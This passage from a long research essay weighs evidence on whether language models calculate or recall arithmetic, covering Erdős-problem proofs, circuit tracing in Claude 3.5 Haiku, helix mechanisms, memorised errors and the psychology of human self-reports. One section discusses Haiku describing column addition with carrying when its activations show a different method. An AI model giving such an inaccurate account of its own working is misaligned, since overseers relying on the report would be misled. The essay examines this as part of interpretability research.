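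One of those experiments suggests calculation rather than recall. The models quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when about 15 in every 100,000 of their further training examples used it. Zhao and colleagues saw this as a sign that the models need similar patterns in their training text. But a lookup table built from those examples would answer only the questions in them. The models had evidently learned procedures, though much narrower ones than a person would learn from the same examples.

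Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that one can learn little from a model with about 600,000 parameters about models many thousands of times bigger. He added that the team never tested people, who also do badly outside the areas they know, and that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning because it never requires a choice between approaches. In a later revision, Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and further trained existing models of 8 and 14 billion, with similar results. This partly answers the objection about size, although the task is still artificial. The objection about reasoning is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but a task that needs only computation can still test whether a model computes.

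Other researchers search an existing model's training text. Li and colleagues could do this with OLMo 2 because its training text is public. For each token in a faulty step, they took the 20 candidates the model rated most likely and compared this ranking with how often each candidate follows the same preceding words in the training text. They also checked how often the candidates appear together with important words from the question or from earlier in the answer. In one example, a list of nine fruit names contained "pitanga" six times, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The words "appearing 5" are common in the training text, and the two rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.81).

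The immediately preceding words had the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary school problems. One of the three scores always has to be the highest, so this does not mean that memorised phrases caused 67% of the errors. Better evidence is that the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random. Correct steps had higher scores than faulty ones on familiar problems, and generally lower scores on unusual ones. Memorised phrases may well help on familiar problems and mislead on unusual ones, but these are correlations, and a model that had calculated correctly would often write a common phrase too.

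In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) looked for training documents that had influenced a model's answers. If a model had stored an answer, the document containing it should matter for that question and hardly at all for others. They found roughly this for factual questions in two models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For simple mathematical questions, the same documents tended to matter across all questions of one type, and many showed how to get a solution with a formula or code. The study covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text and three kinds of mathematical task. Within those limits, it is some of the best evidence that models store methods and apply them to new numbers.

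### Problems that nobody had solved

Outsiders cannot search the training text of the leading commercial models, but they can ask for something nobody has written down. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. A problem may be listed as open only because the list's keeper has missed a paper, so this kind of test works best with problems that many people have studied closely.

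*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 such conjectures, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in September. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems as the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

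One of the two problems involves a set of n different whole numbers and the sums of every pair of them. The quantity of interest is the number of different primes that divide at least one of those sums. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that this number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős asked whether it always grows faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does, and the strongest version of the proof shows that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

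With bigger budgets for further attempts, the model raised its total to five. All its attempts together cost more than $220,000. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the results. Many of those solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released at once. The training text of every model Epoch AI had tested by then ended by June, before the first of these solutions appeared.

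The 66 failures in the main run are weak evidence about recall, because mathematicians had failed on the same problems for decades. Writing a proof in Lean can also be a huge job in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The successes rule out a stored answer or stored working, because no proof existed when the training text was written, but they do not rule out stored methods. The model could also draw on an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only a straightforward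 adaptation of a well-known technique.

GPT-6 Astra was probably not repeating one hidden text, because it proved the result about primes in all four of its attempts, and Bloom's first impression is that these contain three distinct arguments. A combination of known methods also doesn't have to be obvious. Quanta Magazine reported that one earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

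Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, in which they combine pieces of their training data. Solving an open problem cannot refute this, because the pieces may all have been in that data. But if every new proof built from known techniques counts as retrieval, so do most proofs by human mathematicians, and so does adding 4,718 to 2,596 using memorized digit sums and a memorized carrying rule. In each case, the solver may have memorized the method but still has to work out a result it has not memorized.

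## How language models calculate without writing steps

Testing a model on new problems can show that it can calculate, but researchers have to examine its activations to find out how it got 95 for 36 + 59. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that answered 95 and then described carrying the 1. They gave it only the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95 without writing any steps.

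### Two paths to 95

The path that estimates the size of the sum combined activations for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" to produce "a sum near 92". The parallel path for the last digit combined "a number ending in 6" and "a number ending in 9" to produce "a sum ending in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributed.

The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95. In column addition, the carried 1 makes the tens digit a 9 instead of an 8. Haiku's estimate already accounts for this carry because it is based on both whole numbers, including their ones digits.

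Parts of this process work like a small lookup table. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use *feature* to mean a pattern of activation that a person can label. One of Haiku's features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a sum ending in 5. Another does something similar for the numbers' rough sizes. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. But neither feature matches the sum 36 + 59 to the answer 95.

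Ameisen and colleagues explained why a network needs such features. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each total passes the threshold, so the four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also pass the threshold, even though the sums are 4 and 6. A feature that works directly from the two numbers therefore cannot detect only sums of 5. The network first needs features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, which can then activate a feature for "ends in 5".

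The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995, which is the year Haiku predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku may well have seen citations to that volume in training, but there would be no reason to expect that particular change if it were only recalling a stored date.

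### What an attribution graph shows and misses

This account of Haiku's addition comes from an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features activated which others as Haiku produced one output token. Single neurons, the units inside a layer, are hard to label because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers of Haiku that process information at each position, using 30 million features that are easier to label. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, discarded the weaker connections and grouped similar features by hand. To label the features for addition, they gave Haiku all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

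The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The team tested it on Haiku itself by reversing the sign of a feature's activation. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The estimate of the sum's size hardly changed. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

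A stored answer doesn't explain this pattern well. Damage to a table entry might make the lookup fail, but there is no reason it should keep the 9 and replace the 5. The exact numbers are weaker evidence. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading much into such results.

The graph also misses a lot. On the team's measure, the imitation fails to reproduce about 22% of what Haiku's layers output, and the graph fills this gap with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method takes Haiku's attention as given, so it can show what information moved to the equals sign but not why it moved there. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little except that Haiku had picked option B.

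Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published their successes, and said that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can also mislabel features. The team at first mistook the 6-and-9 feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, and could correct this because they could check every case in arithmetic.

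There is good evidence that the two paths contribute to the answer 95, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. A stored answer of 95 could also contribute through the parts of Haiku that the graph leaves out.

Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended work with attribution graphs, according to the interpretability website Neuronpedia. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, without using an imitation network. Some individual neurons in Llama track the last digit of a sum, some the tens digit, and some whether the sum is odd or even. This result makes it less likely that the features found in Haiku are only a product of the method.

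### Haiku's account of carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in the conversation where it went on to describe column addition. They found the same features as with the bare prompt, so asking in a full sentence had not made Haiku switch to column addition.

The obvious reading is that Haiku gave a false report, because it was asked how it had got the answer and replied in the first person and the past tense. Lindsey and colleagues read the reply this way and described addition as an ability the model has no insight into.

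A more generous reading is that Haiku took the question as a request for a method and correctly explained how to add 36 and 59. Haiku learned such explanations from text people wrote, so the "I" in its reply may just be part of the usual wording rather than a claim about its activations.

The generous reading plausibly explains why Haiku produced those words, but it doesn't make them a true report. On either reading, the reply would mislead anyone who relied on it to learn how Haiku adds. A single exchange can't show which reading is better, but it could help to tell Haiku that the user already knows the school method and wants to know what happened inside the network. If Haiku still described carrying the 1, the generous reading would be hard to defend.

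Neither reading is evidence that the model didn't calculate. People can also misdescribe how they did a sum in their heads, but that doesn't mean they looked the answer up.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Unwritten steps also occur outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". It could have stored the whole sentence, or worked out that the state is Texas and then found its capital. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin.

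To test this, the team ran a similar prompt about Oakland, which is in California, and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt was still about Dallas. Suppressing the Dallas features made it output other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output things that are not capitals.

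A table that paired the Dallas question directly with Austin would have no Texas entry to swap. The swap is therefore strong evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate step it does not write down. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to have used a shortcut as well. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributed without the swap, or whether Haiku would have failed without the Texas step.

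Both steps in the longer route are themselves retrievals. Haiku must have learned from its training text that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, just as it learned that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. It then combined the two facts without writing anything. It also completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, again without writing the intermediate step. The features for 4 + 5 normally favour the output 9, but other features marked the expression as unfinished, so the 9 served as an intermediate result.

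### Adding on a dial

Research on very small networks produced a different explanation of how networks add. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied single-layer transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again after a maximum, as hours do on a clock. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts that such a network at first seems only to memorise its examples. With further training, it also correctly solves sums it has never seen.

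Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the answer is 2. A network can store a position on the dial as the cosine and sine of the angle. A standard identity then gives the position of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

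This rule works for every pair of numbers without a stored answer for each. Other researchers later named the method "Clock" and found that some networks use a variant they called "Pizza". *Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same kind of periodic mechanism in another small model, which uses it whether a problem gives the numbers directly or uses letters to stand for them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this method in three ordinary language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number on four dials, which start again after 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line by its size. They called this representation a generalised helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix. It takes nine values, two for each dial and one for the line.

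The dials give 95 for 36 + 59 as follows:

| Dial starts again after | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The other dials are useful because 95 and 96 are less than four degrees apart on the dial of 100, so a little noise could confuse them. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial of 10 and on opposite sides of the dial of 2. The large dial can therefore give the rough size while the small ones fix the exact number. Haiku divides the calculation in much the same way.

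To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activations for one number in a sum with the values the helix predicts for another number. In GPT-J, this raised the model's score for the answer to the new sum by up to 7.2 points. Copying over the real activations raised it by 8.3 points, while using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

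The researchers also roughly located each part of the addition in GPT-J. Attention first brings the two helices together at the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an output token. But the researchers could not isolate the step in which the network creates the new helix from the two old ones. They hypothesize that this step uses the trigonometric identity, which would make this the Clock method.

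### A bag of heuristics

An earlier paper, Nikankin and colleagues' *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), seems to contradict this conclusion. It argues that language models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic, only a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each narrow down the answer, and that single neurons carry out these rules. For 36 + 59, for example, one neuron might favour sums in the nineties, another sums ending in 5 and another odd sums. None of the three singles out 95, but all of them support it.

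Kantamneni and Tegmark studied much the same models, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement is about description, since a neuron that favours sums ending in 5 can equally be described as a heuristic or as a detector for one position on the dial of 10. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that match the heuristics, and considered their findings broadly consistent with both accounts. They added that the features build on one another in stages, so "graph of heuristics" would be a better name than "bag of heuristics".

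Some differences remain. A few of Haiku's important features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, do not fit on any dial. The accounts also differ on how a network gets from 6 and 9 to a last digit of 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe a lookup, with features for particular pairs of digits. In the Clock account, the network starts at 6 on the dial of 10 and turns it nine places to reach 5, with no stored fact about 6 and 9. It is therefore still unclear whether networks retrieve or calculate the smallest steps, and the answer could differ between models or even between parts of one model. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be just one of several methods in use, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

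On both accounts, the network calculates 95 from partial results about size and remainders rather than retrieving a stored answer. If the parts are heuristics, we should expect errors where the rules overlap badly, but a method that sometimes fails can still be a calculation. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%.

### One adder for months, days and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all before outputting the first token of its answer. It does this rather than moving halfway round a circle of months, even though earlier work had shown that it represents the months in a circle.

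The team showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they moved the activations holding the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model output 14, never a month. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model output February. The stored result also differed for 9 and 21, even though both become September, so at this stage the model had computed a number but not yet a month.

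The model sometimes output 114 instead of 14. The dials in this study start again after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them. Feucht and colleagues suggested that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months.

The model sometimes added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month. It often named the wrong month when the count went well past the end of the year, as in "twenty months after October". But when the team moved the result for such a question into an addition problem, the model output the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases.

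Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These make up about 0.2% of the layer's neurons and form separate groups for the different dials. Llama uses its general method for adding in tens and then adapts the result, whereas the small networks that Nanda and colleagues studied add directly on a dial of the size that the problem requires. Reuse on this scale is good evidence against separate tables for each kind of question.

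To change the model's answer by turning the dials, the researchers had to enlarge them to many times their natural size. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Other parts of the model may normally contribute enough to the answer that a smaller change would not alter it.

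### Longer sums and more numbers

Nearly all these findings come from adding two numbers no larger than 100, and longer sums raise a new difficulty. A model outputs digits from left to right, but carries move from right to left. For example, 445 + 556 is 1,001, and the model must account for a carry that begins in the last column before it outputs the first digit. If the second number were 554, the sum would be 999, with no carries.

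*The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, separates the total of the digits in a column from the carry that comes in from the right. This distinction helps show why a model that outputs one digit at a time and looks only one column ahead would usually guess the carry correctly when adding two numbers. If the digits in that column total 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they total 10 or more, there is one. Only a total of 9 leaves the carry uncertain, which happens 10% of the time with random digits.

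With four numbers, the carry into that next column can be anything from 0 to 3. If the column's digits add up to 18, it passes on a carry of 1 or 2, depending on columns outside the model's one-digit lookahead. The carry is uncertain whenever the digits' sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in 30% of cases. With six numbers, it is uncertain in half of cases. A one-digit lookahead would therefore seem nearly adequate on pairs of numbers but fail badly on long lists.

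Models can also avoid some carries by handling several digits as one token. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for each number up to 999. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it must also have some way to combine them, as Kantamneni and Tegmark pointed out. A finding about how one model adds may therefore not hold for another.

A small network built for arithmetic is much easier to understand than a general language model. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add multi-digit numbers and claimed to have verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. Nobody has done this for addition in a general language model.

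### Memorised wrong sums

Storage and calculation can also be hard to separate inside a network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). Every digit of each wrong answer was incorrect, so a model could learn these answers only by memorizing them. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers they had seen and still added new numbers correctly.

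Early in training, the models gave the correct first digit even for sums that the training text always got wrong. They memorised the errors only later, and memorising did not replace the addition. Du and colleagues read the upcoming first digit from the activations after each layer of a four-layer model. Near the end of the network, they could still read the correct digit for about half of the memorised sums, and the wrong one for only about a tenth. After the last layer, they almost always read the wrong digit. The model apparently worked out the correct sum and then changed it.

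A second task tested whether the memorised answers depended on the calculation. The models learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" from examples that again included some wrong answers. A model has to identify the mentor to work out the true answer, but it could recall a memorised answer without doing so. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the models became less likely to output even the memorised answers. Unlike entries in a table, the memories were spread over many parts of the network and relied partly on the general mechanism.

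These models were tiny and trained on artificial data, and large ones may store exceptions differently. But the result suggests that a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, could find a correct sum inside a model that is about to output a memorised wrong one. To show that an answer came from a calculation, researchers also have to change the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes with it, as it did when Texas was replaced with California.

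## How well people report their own calculations

Psychologists cannot trace a sum through a person's brain in as much detail as researchers traced one through Haiku. They mostly rely on how long people take to answer and on what people say they did. They have compared these two kinds of evidence for decades, and the two do not always match.

### Timing a sum

A child who is learning to add 3 and 6 may count out both numbers on her fingers. Later, she may start at 6 and count on three more, "7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the *min strategy*, because the number of steps equals the smaller (minimum) number. Eventually she may just remember that the answer is 9. People also use sums they know to work out ones they don't. For example, someone might work out 9 + 7 by taking 1 from 10 + 7.

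Response times can help distinguish these strategies. Counting on takes one step for 6 + 1 and three for 6 + 3, so a person who counts should take longer as the smaller number grows. On the simplest view, a person who remembers the answer should take about the same time for both sums.

In *On the Problem-Size Effect in Small Additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount the study that started this line of research. In 1972, Groen and Parkman gave first graders sums no larger than 5 + 4 and timed them as they pressed a button for the answer. The smaller number in each sum best predicted the children's times, which rose by 410 milliseconds for every extra unit in that number. The children answered doubles such as 3 + 3 quickly whatever their size, so they had probably memorised them.

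Adults' times rose by only 20 milliseconds per unit. That seemed far too fast for counting, since people need about 125 milliseconds per letter to recite the alphabet silently, according to Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021). Groen and Parkman concluded that adults nearly always retrieve the answer and count only when retrieval fails, on about 5% of trials. If each counting step takes 400 milliseconds on those trials, the average over all trials rises by 20 milliseconds per unit (5% of 400).

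But average response times can mislead about children in the same way. Suppose a girl counts on at 800 milliseconds per step in half her trials and remembers the answer in the other half. Her average time will rise by 400 milliseconds per step, as if she counted on in every trial, twice as fast.

### Siegler's children

In a 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, the psychologist Robert Siegler timed young children as they added and asked them how they had solved the problems. When he averaged over all the trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller of the two numbers, as they had in earlier studies. Anyone who had only the averages would have wrongly concluded that the children always counted on from the larger number.

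The children reported counting on in only 36% of trials. In the rest, they said that they counted from one, remembered the answer, broke the problem into easier ones or guessed.

These reports might have been wrong, but Siegler could check them against the time children took to answer. When he sorted the trials by the strategy the child reported, each strategy had its own pattern of times. The smaller number predicted the times very well on trials where children said they had counted on, and much less well on the rest. If the children had made up their reports, the groups should have had much the same pattern.

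Siegler concluded that "the min model is wrong", although it described about a third of the trials. The response times alone had led to the wrong conclusion, which Siegler corrected using the children's accounts. Those accounts were believable largely because they matched the response times once the times were sorted by reported method.

### What people can report

When Siegler did this work, many psychologists still distrusted such accounts. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, complained that their colleagues dismissed quite different things as "introspection", and proposed a theory of which reports to trust. In their theory, people can accurately report what is in short-term memory, which holds the small amount of information they are attending to at the moment. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

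The timing of the report therefore matters. Someone who thinks aloud while adding 36 and 59 might say "fifteen, carry the one". Ericsson and Simon call this a concurrent report, and they argued that thinking aloud does not change how people think, provided they only voice what they are already attending to. A retrospective report comes afterwards and depends on what the person still remembers. It works best straight after a single problem. By the end of a long session, memories of individual problems have faded, and people may answer a question such as "How did you do these tasks?" with a general description. The woman who got 95 from 36 + 60 − 1 might well say that she used column addition.

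The theory also predicts gaps in an honest report. A person who carried a 1 in her head can say so, but if she has known since childhood that 6 and 9 make 15, she cannot say how she got the 15. Ericsson and Simon noted that a process tends to become automatic with practice, which leaves the person few or no intermediate results to notice.

They did not want researchers to take people at their word. Someone who merely agrees that he used subgoals to solve a problem may be guessing. If he names particular subgoals that suit the problem and fit the other evidence, his report is much harder to explain unless he remembers them. By the same reasoning, "I carried" is weaker evidence than "I had 15, so I carried 1 and then had 9 tens".

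### Causes that people miss

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position affected the choice. Yet no shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all the shoppers denied it when the researchers suggested it. They typically cited quality instead.

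Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation draw on common beliefs about why someone would choose a pair of stockings, rather than looking inward. An onlooker could do the same. Ericsson and Simon summarise the evidence as showing that people who explained their behaviour afterwards were no more accurate than observers in identifying what had influenced it. On this view, a shopper's account of her choice resembles Claude's account of carrying the 1.

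Ericsson and Simon accepted the results but thought they fitted their own theory. The shoppers had never attended to position, so they had no memory of its effect and could only infer a reason. The question also asked for a cause, which is harder to observe than a step. The effect of position shows up only in the combined choices of many shoppers. Even without it, about 25% would have picked the rightmost pair, so some who denied that position had swayed them may have been correct.

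This reply limits what the stockings study shows about arithmetic. "What did you do after you added 6 and 9?" is about something the person may have attended to, whereas "Why did you choose that method?" is much closer to the question the shoppers got wrong. But the reply doesn't make every report of a step reliable, because people seldom know whether they are remembering a step or inferring it, and they can sound equally confident either way.

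Asking people how they calculated can also influence what they report. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling Stories*, varied the instructions they gave to adults doing simple arithmetic and found that the strategies people reported changed with the instructions. The instructions may have changed only the reports, in which case some of the reports were false. Or they may have changed how people did the sums, in which case the reports could be accurate for those trials but a poor guide to what people do when nobody asks. To guard against the second possibility, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast Automated Counting Procedures in Addition Problem Solving*, collected their reports in a separate session.

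### Do adults remember that 3 + 2 is 5?

Most adults would say they just know 3 + 2, and until recently nearly all psychologists agreed. Barrouillet and Thevenot reopened the question by timing 91 students on the 16 additions of two numbers from 1 to 4, with six trials of each. Except for doubles such as 2 + 2, the times rose by about 20 milliseconds for each increase of one in either number. The sum of the two numbers predicted these times better than their product, which is the predictor used in the 1989 mental-table model.

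They proposed that adults do count, in a sense. With practice, the slow counting of childhood becomes a rapid movement along a mental number line or a memorised sequence of numbers. For 3 + 2, a person would move three places and then two more. Groen and Parkman had dismissed 20 milliseconds as too fast for a counting step, but they were thinking of counting in words.

Nobody had asked the students what they did, so some of them may occasionally have counted slowly. Uittenhove and colleagues therefore tested 90 students on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later, the students did every sum once more and said how they had solved it. The team selected the 51 students who had reported remembering the answer to every sum of two different numbers from 1 to 4, and to at least 90% of all sums up to 10.

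Even these students slowed down as the numbers grew. On the sums they all claimed to remember, each extra unit added about 45 milliseconds, and their average times ran from 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to 918 for 4 + 3. Times did not rise in this way for sums with a total of 7 to 10 and one number above 4, such as 5 + 3. Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that people retrieve the answers to those sums but use automatic counting for the smallest ones, because attention can hold only about four items at once. The counting finishes so quickly that people notice only the result and mistake it for a memory.

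In *"Compacted" Procedures for Adults' Simple Addition*, Chen and Campbell (2017) rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that the 51 students added 1 and 4 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 and 3, although both sums should take five steps. They also saw no real boundary at 4, because times kept rising until the total reached 8. A computer model that does no counting, and in which similar sums interfere with one another in memory, closely matched the times for the smallest sums (correlation 0.96).

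They also objected that the students described their strategies a week after the timed trials, by which point they had practised every sum six times. Someone who worked out 4 + 3 in the first session might have remembered it by the second, and the team would have classed all her earlier trials as retrieval. A few slow trials of this kind could produce much of the rise. The team asked later because asking on every trial may change what people do, as Kirk and Ashcraft warned, but the delay makes it uncertain what the students did on the timed trials.

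Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied in *Are Small Additions Solved by Direct Retrieval from Memory or Automated Counting Procedures?* that Chen and Campbell could make the boundary at 4 disappear only by leaving out sums that come to 9 or 10. They added that the interference model predicts that times also rise for the larger of the small sums, where the students' times had stayed flat.

Chen and Campbell's best evidence comes from experiments on practice, which the reply does not address. Practising a procedure should make a person faster at any problem that uses it. In a series of experiments by Campbell and his colleagues, adults who practised some sums, such as 4 + 3, got no faster at others, such as 3 + 2. Practice did carry over between problems that people solve by a rule, such as adding 0, and between problems that make them count through the alphabet, such as B + 5 = G. If adults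 counted to solve 3 + 2, practice should have carried over there too. People did get faster at the sums they repeated, which counts against the possible objection that thousands of earlier sums had already made their counting as fast as it could get.

The dispute continued in 2026. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-Size Effect in 6 and 12-Year-Old Children*, tested 61 first and sixth graders and found that sums other than doubles took longer as the numbers grew, in both age groups. They thought this fitted retrieval better, because the counting theory predicts a difference between the smallest sums and the slightly larger ones. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a model that uses either memory or an increasingly fast counting procedure, whichever should be quicker. The model reproduced the behaviour of adults who spent three weeks learning to add in the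 alphabet, and it ended up using both methods. The practice experiments seem to favour memory for now, at least for ordinary sums.

The students' sense of just knowing an answer can't show whether they retrieved it or counted quickly, because either way they would notice the answer arriving without any steps. Uittenhove and colleagues had described retrieval to them as remembering an answer "that comes spontaneously to your mind", which fits the experience on either theory. The students may have reported that experience accurately, but they could have taken steps without noticing them.

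### Checking a report against something else

Researchers in this field largely accept a report when an independent measure agrees with it. Siegler's sorted response times are one such measure. *Third Graders' Verbal Reports of Multiplication Strategy Use* applies the same test to 106 Dutch schoolchildren, who solved simple multiplication problems and then said how they had done it. Their speed, accuracy and errors largely matched what earlier research would predict for the strategies they reported.

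In Uittenhove and colleagues' data, response times support some of the students' reports but not others. With totals above 10, students who said they had counted took longer when the smaller number was larger (correlation 0.74), as counting on requires. Students who said they had split a number to reach 10 first, turning 9 + 3 into 9 + 1 + 2, were faster when the two numbers were further apart (correlation −0.78). This makes sense because a number close to 10 needs only a small piece of the other. Both patterns would be hard to explain if the students had not mostly done what they said. For small sums such as 3 + 2, response times did not support the same students' reports of remembering the answer, because the times rose in a way that proponents of both theories claim to explain.

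A person's report of how they calculated has to be checked against an independent measure that would come out differently if the report were false. Response times can serve for children who count slowly, taking nearly half a second per step. For adults adding 3 + 2, a better test is whether practice on one sum speeds up another, since the result should differ depending on whether they retrieve the answer from memory or count.

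## What writing out steps adds to a calculation

A person adding on paper writes down the carried 1 so they can add it to the next column. The reports that psychologists collect after a sum don't help with the calculation, because the person already has the answer. The steps that a language model writes before its answer could help it calculate, as the carried 1 helps the person, and the design of a transformer gives a reason to expect this.

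### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have produced, so a model with 40 layers can do at most 40 layers of work in sequence before it outputs a token. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

Within a single pass, no other layer can use a result that first appears in the top layer. Attention can't send it back down, because it only passes information upwards, from one layer to the next. But if the model outputs the result as a token, the next pass takes that token in at the bottom, and all 40 layers can use it.

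Suppose a model has to determine whether the list 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 contains an odd number of 1s. It can keep a running record, writing 1 for "odd so far" and 0 for "even so far", which gives 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1. The last entry is 1, so the total is odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit of the list, so each takes the same small amount of work whether the list has eight digits or 8,000.

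Without the record, the model has to find the answer in one pass. It could combine the digits in pairs to get 1 0 1 1, then combine those results the same way to get 1 0, and finally 1. Eight digits take three rounds, and each further round doubles the length of the list the model can handle. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of rounds, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

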